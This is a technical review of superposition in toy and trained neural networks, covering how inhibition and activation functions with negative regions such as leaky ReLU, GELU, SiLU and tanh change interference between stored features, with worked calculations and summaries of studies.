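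At a squared length of 0.5, j's output is too low on its own, and positive interference can make up the shortfall. Positive and negative overlap give the same loss at c = 0.2, and above that positive overlap gives a lower loss. In general, the best non-negative overlap is c(1 − s), which increases with both the co-occurrence c and the shortfall 1 − s in j's own signal. Tight bottlenecks and weight decay both shorten feature directions, which helps explain why Prieto and colleagues found constructive interference mainly under those conditions.

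The formula leaves out biases and covers only one interfering feature at a time. Prieto and colleagues say they do not yet have a complete mathematical account of when a network uses constructive interference and when it filters interference out.

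## How inhibition turns positive interference into negative

In the ReLU output model, a network makes interference negative by placing feature directions more than 90 degrees apart. This doesn't work for features that share a neuron with its own ReLU, because the neuron's activity is never negative, so any feature that activates it raises every output the neuron excites. The network can still make the interference negative through inhibition, where a second neuron lowers the affected output.

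### The absolute-value model

Elhage and colleagues found this in a network that had to compute something new from its input. The features are sparse as before, but active values are uniform between −1 and 1, and the target for each feature is its absolute value. The network has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons and separate weights for its two steps:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The inputs can be negative but the targets cannot, so the output ReLU still removes only errors.

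Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one ReLU neuron can compute one of the two terms in an absolute value. An exact solution therefore takes two neurons per feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

The researchers then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features exactly. Each feature was 20 per cent less important than the one before. When features were often active, each neuron responded to only one feature. At an activation probability of about 0.1, a few neurons responded to several features, and at 0.001 every neuron did. Between those probabilities, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. The neurons for the most important features tended to stay dedicated to them. The losses don't show how much superposition helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

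### Two features in one neuron

Suppose a neuron has input weights of 1 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2, and output weights of 1 to both outputs. Its activity is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so it computes the positive half of |x₁| and the negative half of |x₂|. Other neurons compute the remaining halves.

When x₁ = 1 and feature 2 is absent, the neuron's activity is 1. Output 1 is correct, but output 2 is also 1 and should be 0. When x₂ = −1 and feature 1 is absent, output 2 is correct and output 1 is wrong by 1. The opposite input weights only determine which sign of each feature activates the neuron, and they don't make the interference negative.

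In one of the networks, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that weight their two features unequally, a pattern they call asymmetric superposition. Their example has input weights (2, −½) and output weights (½, 2). A positive x₁ produces an activity of 2x₁, which adds x₁ to output 1 and 4x₁ to output 2. A negative x₂ produces an activity of |x₂|/2, which adds |x₂| to output 2 and |x₂|/4 to output 1. Both features produce their own outputs correctly, but feature 1 disturbs output 2 much more than feature 2 disturbs output 1.

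Unequal weights alone increase the total error. As long as each feature produces its own output correctly, the two interferences multiply to 1, so reducing one increases the other. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal.

The network cannot remove the interference at output 2 by reducing feature 2's output weight, because feature 2's own signal passes through the same weight. It needs another neuron that responds to feature 1 and has a negative weight to output 2. Suppose this neuron subtracts 5x₁. The interference at output 2 is then 4x₁ − 5x₁ = −x₁, which the output ReLU sets to zero. The table shows the result when one feature at a time has an absolute value of 1.

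| Arrangement | Interference at output 2 | Interference at output 1 | Squared error after the output ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal weights, output 2 inhibited | 0 or less | 1 | 1 |
| Unequal weights | 4 | ¼ | 16 + 1/16 |
| Unequal weights, output 2 inhibited | 0 or less | ¼ | 1/16 |

The unequal weights move nearly all the interference to one output, where a single inhibiting neuron can remove it. More unequal input weights, such as 3 and −⅓, would reduce the remaining squared error on these inputs to 1/81, but the second neuron would have to cancel an interference of 9.

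### When both features are active

As with antipodal pairs, the error appears when both features are active, but here it also depends on the sign of feature 2 and the strength of the inhibition. The table gives the value of output 2 when x₁ = 0.4, assuming a separate neuron computes the positive half of |x₂|.

| x₂ | Correct output 2 | No inhibition | Inhibition of 4x₁ | Inhibition of 5x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
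| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| +0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the inhibition exactly cancels the interference, feature 2 survives when it is negative, though any additional inhibition reduces its signal. When feature 2 is positive, it disappears even with exact cancellation, because it reduces the shared neuron's activity. That reduction lowers output 2 by 0.6, which cancels the 0.6 that the separate neuron adds.

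Output 1 is much less affected. It is 0.55 when x₂ is −0.6 and 0.25 when x₂ is +0.6, so it is off by 0.15 either way. The arrangement reduces the error in feature 1 by increasing the error in feature 2.

### What the inhibiting neuron has to share

Inhibition saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also computes something else. If that neuron responded only to positive values of feature 1, it could compute that half of |x₁| itself, and the first neuron could handle only feature 2. The two neurons would then compute two halves without interference.

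A small constructed example, not taken from the trained network, shows how this can work. Let the inhibiting neuron also compute the positive half of a third feature's absolute value:

A = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), B = ReLU(¼x₁ + x₃)

The outputs are ReLU(½A), ReLU(2A − 16B) and ReLU(B).

| Only active feature | A | B | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | ¼ | 1 | 0 | ¼ | 1/16 |
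| x₂ = −1 | ½ | 0 | ¼ | 1 | 0 | 1/16 |
| x₃ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two neurons now compute three halves with a total squared error of 1/8, whereas computing two perfectly and dropping the third would give an error of 1. The improvement depends on the output ReLU. Without it, the readout of −16 for feature 2 in the last row would have a squared error of 256. The example is also fragile when features occur together, since an x₃ of only 0.1 subtracts 1.6 from output 2 and erases feature 2.

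The evidence for the trained version is narrow. Elhage and colleagues found two instances, each made of two neurons, in one network that used only a little superposition. Some of the network's other weights did not fit the explanation, and the researchers believed these acted as small conditional biases. Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism established only in that toy setting.

### Excitation and inhibition in narrower networks

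*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* tests the idea more systematically. It focuses mainly on vision models and examines what prevents a feature from responding to the wrong image. It calculates how much each hidden neuron contributes to an output by multiplying the neuron's activity by the output's gradient with respect to that activity. Adding up the positive and negative contributions separately gives the output's total excitation and total inhibition. An image is "maximally tense" for a feature if both totals are large.

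The researchers trained absolute-value networks with six features and 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons. Each feature was zero 99 per cent of the time. Such sparse data made training difficult, so they started from 1,000 random seeds and kept the best network for each size. They then activated one feature at a time, with the value 1 or −1, and measured excitation and inhibition at all six outputs.

With 12 neurons, an active feature excited its own output and had no effect on the others. In the narrower networks, it both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Excitation exceeded inhibition only at the correct output. So positive interference occurred inside these networks, but inhibition offset it before the output ReLU. This supports the general account of inhibition given in 2022, though the study did not check whether the shared neurons had unequal weights.

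The study also tested every combination of the values −1, 0 and 1 across the six features. The network with 12 neurons made no errors. In the narrower networks, the loss rose with the number of active features, as the calculation above predicts. The appendix gives the training range as 0 to 1, but this is probably a mistake, because training only on positive values would not have taught the network the correct outputs for −1.

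### Inhibition for other reasons

Finding inhibition does not prove that a network uses superposition. The same study trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons can compute it exactly:

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1)

The second term is needed because switching on b when a is already on has to lower the output from 1 to 0. If every weight were positive or zero, increasing an input could never lower an output. XOR therefore requires inhibition even when every pair of inputs has its own neurons. In the study, the 12-neuron network for six XORs had both excitation and inhibition at the correct output. Narrower networks also had both at unrelated outputs, as in the absolute-value experiment.

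The two causes of inhibition are hard to separate in a large vision model because nobody knows in advance how it should compute its features. The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They reasoned that a feature stored in superposition should both excite and inhibit many units in the next layer, so the same images should produce large positive and negative contributions to many of them. For 20 random units in each layer, they compared the images that activated a unit most strongly with those that produced the largest contributions of either sign. The images that activated units most strongly differed between units at every depth, but in deeper layers, many of the same images produced the largest contributions to different units.

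Some images ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. They usually showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. The study interprets this as a sign of superposition rather than of many separate features in one image. But contributions also grow with a layer's overall activity, so an image that activates the layer strongly could rank highly for many units without any superposition.

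*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a forum post, describes a simpler network that uses inhibition for a different purpose. Its six neurons were trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. A couple of neurons added evidence for valid pairs. Others worked in twos, one computing ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of a score for the first name and a score for the last name. Matching names had opposite scores, so s was zero and neither neuron was active. For any other combination, one of the two was active and lowered the network's output. This part of the network did not use superposition, which had been expected to explain the whole network.

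### Later searches for computation in superposition

Later studies have mostly looked for networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, rather than for this pattern. One candidate from 2025, with 50 ReLU neurons, appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features, because its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended term in the training targets, which mixed other features' values into each feature's target. Without this term, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better than if they had computed only 50 functions. A network trained with the term lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it.

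These networks had no ReLU at the output, so they could not have benefited from strong inhibition as the absolute-value model did. This may help explain why they dropped half the features while the 2022 networks shared neurons, but the experiments also differed in target function and feature weighting.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the unintended term. The network still computed half of the features and ignored the others when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. Changing to the fourth power therefore greatly increases the loss from dropping a few features relative to the loss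 from small errors spread over many.

The network gave each feature weights of about 0.34 to between five and seven neurons and about −0.02 to all the others, which differs from the 2022 pattern. When a feature is positive and active alone, the hidden ReLU sets those other neurons to zero, so the small negative weights don't affect the output. Here the network benefits from the asymmetry at its hidden layer instead of its output. These weights cannot be very negative, however, because a feature with the value −1 turns each −0.02 into +0.02 and slightly activates neurons that should be silent. The remaining interference came from neurons shared between features, and the network limited it by making all its outputs too small. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

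*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes another solution in small networks trained on logical formulas. To compute "a and b", a network sends both inputs to the same group of neurons, and each neuron computes roughly ReLU(a + b − 1). Different formulas use different groups, and interference is low because the groups share few neurons. A single stray input is also too weak to activate a neuron with a bias of −1. As formulas became more complex, the networks ran out of sufficiently separate groups. Their accuracy collapsed, and they showed no sign of a fallback strategy.

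Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can also keep interference negative. Shi and colleagues describe work by Sharma and colleagues in which a network has to output each input after a fixed delay. At every step, the network's weights turn the stored input to a new direction. When features are rare and the readout has a ReLU, a stored input causes no error before its output is due if its direction is at least 90 degrees from the readout direction. In the best trained networks with two hidden dimensions, stored inputs turned through angles of roughly 90 to 270 degrees from the readout direction, so they interfered negatively until they were due. These arrangements appeared in about 8 to 54 per cent of the trained models, depending on the experiment.

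## What changes when the activation function has a negative region

Negative interference adds no error at an inactive feature under ReLU because ReLU returns exactly zero for every negative readout. Many networks use activation functions that return negative values instead. Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative readout by a small slope α. GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, follow smooth curves that dip below zero. ELU and tanh level off at −1 as the readout becomes more negative. A function's negative region is the set of inputs for which it returns a value below zero. For these five functions, that set is all negative readouts.

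### The cost of a negative readout

The correct output for an inactive feature is 0, so an interference of z causes a squared error of f(z)², where f is the activation function. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU is z/(1 + e^(−z)). ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative z into e^z − 1.

| Activation function | z = 1 | z = −1 | z = −3 |
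|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| GELU | 0.71 | 0.025 | 0.00002 |
| SiLU | 0.53 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| ELU | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| tanh | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

With this leaky ReLU, an interference of +1 adds 100 times as much squared error as one of −1. The ratio is about 28 for GELU, 7 for SiLU, 2.5 for ELU and 1 for tanh. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) gives a smaller slope for the leaky ReLU, 0.01, which reduces the squared error at −1 to 0.0001.

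As negative interference gets stronger, the squared error at an inactive feature grows without limit under leaky ReLU but stays bounded under GELU and SiLU. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove the bound for functions of the form z·g(z), where g rises from 0 to 1. If such a function has a lowest value, that value is at or below zero and limits how negative the output can be. The squared error therefore never exceeds 0.029 for GELU or 0.078 for SiLU.

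The sign of weak interference, however, matters much less with the smooth functions, because near zero they produce similar errors for either sign. Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, approximates GELU near zero as z/2 + 0.4z². The first term dominates for small z, so the squared error is about z²/4 for either sign. It is 0.0029 at z = +0.1 and 0.0021 at z = −0.1. In a network with many small overlaps, making them negative therefore reduces the error much less than it would with a ReLU.

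How much a negative dip matters also depends on the scale of the features. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that ReLU keeps its shape when its input is rescaled but GELU does not. If feature values were around 10 instead of 1, GELU's lowest output of −0.17 would hardly matter. A larger network could get the same effect by making readouts ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. The ReLU output model can't do this because it has no next layer and its loss compares the outputs directly with values between 0 and 1, so toy models probably overstate how much these dips matter.

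### The dip in GELU and SiLU

GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 at z = −0.75, and SiLU falls to about −0.28 at z = −1.28. Both then return towards zero as z becomes more negative. Strong negative interference can therefore cause less error than mild negative interference. With GELU, an interference of −2 causes about the same error as one of −0.1.

Rossi explains the shape by imagining a gate that passes z unchanged if z exceeds a random threshold and returns zero otherwise. If the threshold follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly GELU. A logistic distribution gives SiLU, and a threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU. With the normal threshold, the gate is open 23 per cent of the time at z = −0.75, and the average output is noticeably negative. At z = −3, the value that could pass through is larger in magnitude, but the gate is open only 0.13 per cent of the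 time, so the average output is close to zero.

If interference falls between the bottom of the dip and zero, gradient descent pushes the readout back towards zero. If it falls below the bottom, gradient descent pushes the readout further down. With a ReLU, gradient descent doesn't push the readout in either direction in these cases.

Interference from features of varying strength cannot stay in the far negative tail, where the activation's output is near zero and causes little error. In an antipodal pair with directions of length one, a feature with values between 0 and 1 gives its partner readouts between −1 and 0, which cover most of the dip, where the error is larger. Longer directions would push the interference from strong features into the tail, but would also make those features' own outputs too high. With SiLU, a feature of value 1 needs a readout of 1.28 to give an output of 1,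 and its partner then receives −1.28, which is the bottom of the dip.

Rossi trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with a version of GELU whose threshold is uniform between −1.25 and 1.25. The function dips to about −0.16 and returns to exactly zero at −1.25. In one architecture, 89 per cent of neuron inputs fell between −1.25 and 1.25, and only 9 per cent fell below −1.25. These are inputs to hidden neurons, not readouts of known features, but they suggest that few readouts would fall below the dip, where negative interference adds little or no error. The dip did not make the classifiers worse. Over five runs, average test accuracy was 51.3 per cent with this function, 50.9 with GELU and 49.2 with ReLU.

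### Negative biases leak

With a ReLU, a network can use a negative bias to suppress weak positive interference, and the bias adds no error when no features are active because ReLU(b) is zero. The other functions return a negative number for a negative bias, so every feature has a small error even when none are active. At a bias of −0.3, the output is −0.03 for the leaky ReLU, −0.11 for GELU, −0.13 for SiLU and −0.26 for ELU.

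These errors add up when features are rare, because most inputs are then empty. Suppose a network has twenty features, each active in 1 per cent of inputs and each with a GELU output and a bias of −0.3. The empty inputs alone add about 0.21 to the average loss, whereas a network that always returned zero would have a total loss of 0.067. With the leaky ReLU, the leak adds 0.015, more than a fifth of the loss that storing all the features perfectly would remove.

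A much more negative bias would reach GELU's tail, where the leak disappears. But at a bias of −4, a direction's squared length must be about 5.1 for a feature of value 1 to produce the right output, and features weaker than 0.78 no longer produce a positive output.

Training on rare features should therefore push the biases towards zero. This matters most for arrangements with positive interference, such as the pentagon. Most of the pentagon's advantage over dropping the fifth feature comes from negative biases.

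### Leaky ReLU between ReLU and linear

A leaky ReLU with slope 0 is a ReLU, and one with slope 1 is a linear function. The advantage of an antipodal pair disappears as the slope increases from 0 to 1.

Take two equally important features that share one dimension, with opposite directions of squared length s and no biases. When one feature is active with the value x, the readouts are sx and −sx. The outputs are sx and −αsx, so the squared error is

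x²[(1 − s)² + α²s²]

The first term is the error at the active feature and the second is the interference at its partner. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 1/(1 + α²), and the error is then x²α²/(1 + α²). Adding the two one-sparse cases, in units where dropping one feature costs 1, the pair costs

2α²/(1 + α²)

This is less than 1 for every slope α below 1. The gain over dropping a feature is (1 − α²)/(1 + α²), which falls to zero when α reaches 1.

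At α = 1, each feature has an error of ½, which matches the limit Shi and colleagues calculate for a linear readout of two rare features in one dimension.

A leaky ReLU also slightly increases the error when both features in an antipodal pair are active. If their values are 0.9 and 0.4, a slope of 0.1 on negative inputs gives −0.05 for the weaker feature instead of ReLU's 0, so that feature's error grows from 0.40 to 0.45.

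The last column of the table below takes this into account. It gives the activation probability below which keeping the pair gives a lower loss than dropping one feature, assuming the features are independent and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pair has no biases and has the length that minimizes its loss, and the dropped feature's output is set to its mean.

| Slope α | Best squared length, one-sparse inputs | Cost of the pair, one-sparse inputs | Pair is better below p = |
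|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.50 | 1 | Never |

A slope of 0.1 hardly changes the result, because the interference error depends on the square of the slope. Even with a slope of 0.5, the pair is worthwhile if the features are reasonably sparse.

Unequal importance weakens the pair further. Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has a lower importance I. Starting from a network that stores only feature 1, give feature 2 an opposite direction with a small squared length B. On one-sparse inputs, this reduces feature 2's own error by about 2IB and adds an interference error of (1 + I)α²B. Storing feature 2 is worthwhile only if

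I > α²/(2 − α²)

With a ReLU, the right-hand side is zero, so any feature is worth storing once co-activation is rare enough. At a slope of 0.5, a feature less than one seventh as important as the other is not worth storing at any sparsity, because the benefit and the interference error both shrink in proportion to p. At a slope of 1, the network keeps only the more important feature, as Elhage and colleagues found in their linear models.

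### Antipodal pairs with other functions

The same calculation works for the other functions, although for curved ones the result depends on the feature's value. The table uses a feature value of 1, equal lengths and no biases. SELU is a scaled version of ELU that levels off at about −1.76.

| Activation function | Best squared length | Cost of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| SiLU | 1.28 | 0.16 |
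| ELU | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| tanh | 0.55 | 1 |
| SELU | 0.36 | 1.34 |

GELU is nearly as good as a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1. ELU keeps about a third of the possible gain, but with SELU, representing a pair of features is worse than dropping one. At an interference of −1, SELU's squared error is 1.24, higher than its error of 1.10 at +1.

The symmetries in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* help explain these results. ReLU, GELU and SiLU are each the sum of z/2 and an even function, which has the same value at z and −z, so f(z) − f(−z) = z. If one feature of a pair has the value 1 and the directions have length one, the two outputs therefore differ by 1. ReLU returns 1 and 0, whereas GELU returns 0.84 and −0.16, which are both too low by 0.16. Lengthening the directions corrects the active feature's output without making its partner's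 much worse.

Tanh is odd, meaning f(−z) = −f(z), so if the active feature's output is t, its partner's output is −t. The squared error is then (1 − t)² + t², which is at least ½. The pair's total loss is therefore at least 1, the same minimum as in a linear model.

### A comparison of six functions

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a 2023 class project at MIT, replaced the ReLU in the 2022 model with five other functions. The networks had either ten features in five dimensions, each less important than the last, or two features in one dimension. Another experiment compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions. All the features were independent, with values between 0 and 1 when active.

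The networks with tanh stored the most important features and dropped the rest at every sparsity, much like a linear model. Pairing features has no benefit with tanh because tanh returns negative interference at full strength. The project attributes the result to tanh's range, since the targets lie between 0 and 1 and outputs between −1 and 0 are useless. This is partly right, but ELU also returns values between −1 and 0, and with ELU, storing two features as a pair still gives a lower loss than dropping one.

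GELU and SiLU gave similar results. Their networks formed many antipodal pairs, as the low penalty for pairing would suggest, and usually stored no more than two features per neuron, with one of the two dominating. In the two-feature experiment, they often stored only one feature at high sparsity, where nearly all the ReLU networks stored both. The project suggests that GELU and SiLU may be better at picking up sparse signals. A more specific explanation is that an unimportant feature active alone disturbs its important partner under GELU or SiLU, but not under ReLU. Making both features rarer does not change the balance between this interference and the benefit of storing the second feature.

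For evenly spread values, a numerical estimate suggests that pairing a second feature with the first lowers the loss only if the second has at least about a sixth of the first one's importance for SiLU, or a sixteenth for GELU. The 2022 diagram covered importance ratios of up to ten to one, so the estimate could explain the SiLU results but not the GELU ones. The start of training may explain the rest. Near zero, both functions pass on half of every readout, so storing a little of the second feature increases the loss unless that feature has at least about 0.4 of the first one's importance. Gradient descent can then keep storing only one feature even when a full pair would have a lower loss.

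Sigmoid, which returns values between 0 and 1, led to overlap between features as soon as the inputs were at all sparse. Unlike the functions in the first table, it returns 0.5 for a readout of zero, so it needs a negative bias to keep an inactive feature's output low. At a bias of −3, an interference of +1 raises the output only from 0.05 to 0.12, and one of −1 lowers it to 0.02. Moderate interference of either sign therefore adds little error. SoLU also produced widespread overlap. It multiplies each readout by its softmax probability, so each output depends on all the readouts, and no single curve shows how much error a given amount of interference causes.

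In the experiment with 200 features, the ReLU networks plateaued at 1 and ½ dimensions per feature, as they had in 2022, and no other function produced these plateaus. The project's tentative explanation is that ReLU is the only one of the six functions that isn't smooth. But the 2022 measure could also hide a plateau, because it gives ½ for antipodal pairs only if their directions have length one. GELU and SiLU pairs work best with longer directions, so a network made entirely of such pairs would score about 0.4.

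The sigmoid and SoLU results have the same problem. The project reports nearly 20 features per dimension, but 200 features in 20 dimensions is at most ten per dimension. If the project used the 2022 measure, the excess comes from long feature vectors. That would fit the project's observation that a sigmoid needs very large readouts to get close to 0 or 1.

The project provides useful evidence about which weight patterns appear, especially for tanh, where the result matches the calculation. Its evidence about why they appear is weaker because the activation functions differ in range, smoothness and output at zero all at once.

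### Further comparisons in toy models

In informal reruns of the 2022 experiments with more than twenty other activation functions, leaky ReLU, GELU and softplus (a smooth function that is always positive) produced the most superposition. ELU and CELU (identical at CELU's usual setting) produced less, and SELU produced very little. Apart from softplus, which needs a negative bias, this order matches that of the pair losses above. The reruns relied on inspecting plots of the weights, and they gave conflicting results for sigmoid. The models' losses differed little between functions, even when the geometry changed a lot.

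Scherlis and colleagues compared quadratic, ReLU and GELU activations in their own model and in the 2022 autoencoder. They placed six features in three or five dimensions and varied the sparsity and the importance of one feature. In their own model, changing the activation also changed the function the network had to compute.

Their own model behaved similarly with all three functions. At mild sparsity, a feature switched abruptly from no capacity to a full dimension as its importance grew, and at high sparsity its capacity rose smoothly. In the autoencoder, features had a capacity close to ½ over a large region, which they interpret as antipodal pairs. The superposed region was also wider in the autoencoder. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the others shared its dimension.

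Scherlis and colleagues say only that some of these differences depend on "the nonlinearity and/or model". Feature capacity in an antipodal pair stays at ½ even when the directions are longer, so their results can be consistent with the class project's even if GELU networks form pairs as readily as ReLU networks.

### Varying the slope

In *Controlling Superposition*, a set of experiments on the 2022 toy model, Thomas Walker gradually raised a leaky ReLU's slope for negative inputs from 0 to 1. As the slope increased, the models stored fewer and fewer features in superposition, as the formula for antipodal pairs would suggest.

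A second set of toy models had five features, three for colour and two for shape. Every training input combined one colour with one shape, such as a red square. The training loss rose with the slope in models with two hidden dimensions but hardly changed in models with three. Walker takes this as a sign that more dimensions put less pressure on the non-linearity.

A simpler explanation for the flat loss is that exactly one colour and one shape are always present, so the five values vary along only three independent directions, two for colour and one for shape. A linear model with three dimensions and biases can reproduce every training input exactly, so the flat loss shows only that this task needs no superposition in three dimensions.

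The most strongly negative interference appeared in the ReLU models and weakened once the slope for negative inputs was above zero. The gradient could explain why even a small slope matters. With a ReLU, a negative overlap produces no gradient when only one feature is active. With a slope of 0.1, the gradient is a hundredth of the linear one, but it always pushes the feature directions back towards a right angle. A small slope can therefore change how the directions are arranged over a long training run while barely affecting the loss. This explanation considers one active feature at a time, though, and every training input here had two, which complicates it.

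### Leaky ReLU in InceptionV1

Walker then tested InceptionV1, an image classifier trained with ReLUs. He replaced the ReLUs in one block of layers at a time with leaky ReLUs, without retraining, and measured accuracy on a subset of ImageNet. He reasoned that accuracy should drop more when negative values get through in a block that relies heavily on superposition.

Blocks 3a and 4e suffered most and 5b suffered least. This partly fits Walker's expectations. Block 3a has few neurons and probably represents many sparse textures, and earlier work had found polysemantic neurons in 4e. Block 5b comes last and has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 classes, so it may be able to keep its features separate.

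Changing block 4e also concentrated the predictions in a few classes. In a sample of 4,096 images, the network predicted "buckle" for 1,093 (27 per cent) and "mask" for 326. Walker suggests that interference pushed the inputs to later neurons' ReLUs below zero, so those ReLUs output zero.

He also changed single neurons. Changing a known polysemantic neuron in 4e had a large effect on the network's confidence in some classes, while changing a randomly chosen neuron in 3a had a smaller effect. Because he compared only one neuron of each kind, and they were in different blocks, the difference could be due to something other than polysemanticity.

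The block results show that the trained network depends on its ReLUs, but they don't show that superposition is the reason. During training, a ReLU passes back no gradient for a negative input, so nothing limits how negative a neuron's input becomes on images that do not activate it. Swapping in a leaky ReLU after training passes these values to the next layer. Even a network with a separate neuron for each feature would perform worse after the swap if it used its ReLUs to compute thresholds or exceptions. The block's position also matters, because a disturbance in 3a passes through many more layers than one in 5b.

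Walker trained autoencoders on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with hidden sizes from 8 to 64, and applied leaky ReLU slopes from 0 to 1 at the narrowest layer. The reconstruction error was similar at every slope when the network had trained with that slope, but could rise sharply when he changed the slope after training. Networks trained with slopes closer to 1 were less sensitive to such changes. A classifier with 16 hidden neurons lost little accuracy from the same changes. The damage in InceptionV1 may therefore be due more to weights adapted to a ReLU than to the limits of leaky ReLUs.

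### Effects beyond the negative region

Changing the activation function can affect the geometry without changing how the network treats negative interference. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their activation function. One applied tanh to each neuron separately. The other applied tanh to the length of the whole vector and kept its direction, so no direction in the space was special. The representations tended to gather into discrete clusters with the per-neuron tanh and stayed continuous with the other. Bird found a similar contrast with variants of leaky ReLU.

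Both versions of tanh treat positive and negative values symmetrically, so the sign of interference cannot explain the clusters. Applying a function to each neuron separately is enough to distinguish the neuron directions from other directions. Bird changed the activation inside the network, whereas the ReLU output model applies its activation to the outputs, but the result still suggests that not every difference between activation functions comes from their negative regions.

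The sign of interference also matters less when a network stores very many features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies how the loss of a toy model falls as the width m of its hidden vector grows. With strong superposition, the loss depended mainly on the squared overlaps between directions and was roughly proportional to 1/m. The ReLU and the biases did not affect this trend. If positive and negative overlaps are equally common, a leaky ReLU with slope α for negative inputs leaves a fraction (1 + α²)/2 of the linear interference error, which is ½ for a ReLU and 1 for a linear readout. The slope therefore changes the size of the loss but not how quickly it falls with width.

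Negative outputs can be useful when a later layer adds many outputs together. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that interference with an average of zero partly cancels in a linear network. A ReLU removes the negative half, so the remaining interference has a positive average that accumulates. If the interference is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average output of an inactive feature is about 0.10 with a ReLU and 0.09 with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.1, but only 0.024 with GELU. Summed over 1,000 inactive features with equal weights, the totals are about 100, 90 and 24, where the correct total is 0. A later bias could subtract a constant, but the error varies between inputs because it grows with the number of active features. The loss in the ReLU output model does not measure this effect because it scores each output separately.

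## Evidence from trained networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on made-up features. In larger networks, researchers have found pairs of opposite directions and tested whether the negative outputs of GELU and SiLU carry anything besides noise. A network can contain such pairs and still store information in its negative outputs, so finding the pairs does not show that those outputs are only noise.

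### Opposite filters in image classifiers

The oldest example predates the work on superposition. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) examined AlexNet, an image classifier with ReLUs. AlexNet's early layers apply filters, which are small sets of weights, at every position in an image. A filter's output is positive where the image matches its pattern, such as an edge from dark to light, and negative where it matches the reverse pattern.

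The researchers scaled each filter to length one and paired it with the other filter that gave the lowest inner product. In the first layer, paired filters tended to be nearly exact opposites, whereas for random filters the lowest inner product was only slightly below zero. The pairing weakened from layer to layer.

Shang and colleagues thought the ReLU was responsible for these pairs. It sets a filter's negative responses to zero, so a network that needs to detect both a pattern and its negative has to learn a second filter with the signs reversed. They built an activation function, CReLU, that returns both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) for every filter. In a network trained with CReLU in its first four layers, the pairs disappeared from those layers, and the lowest inner products there looked like those of random filters.

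This is good evidence that ReLUs lead networks to learn opposite directions for patterns that exclude each other, but it is not evidence about superposition. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters that each take 363 inputs, so all of them could be at right angles, and a shortage of dimensions does not explain the pairs. The pairs preserve both the positive and negative parts of a signed number.

CReLU also made the networks more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a CReLU network with half as many filters had an average error of 9.4 per cent, against 10.2 per cent for the original. On ImageNet, using CReLU in the first four layers reduced the error from 41.8 to 39.8 per cent, but using it in every layer reduced it only to 40.9 per cent. This fits the finding that pairs occur mainly in early layers.

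Later layers did not simply recombine the two halves into one signed number. If they had, each half's outgoing weights would have been the negatives of the other's, but the average correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.13 to 0.46 across seven layers.

### Opposite latents in language models

Researchers estimate a language model's features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden vector from the model and computes a long list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs the vector by multiplying each latent by a direction and adding the results. Each direction is an estimate of a feature direction. In most designs, latents cannot be negative.

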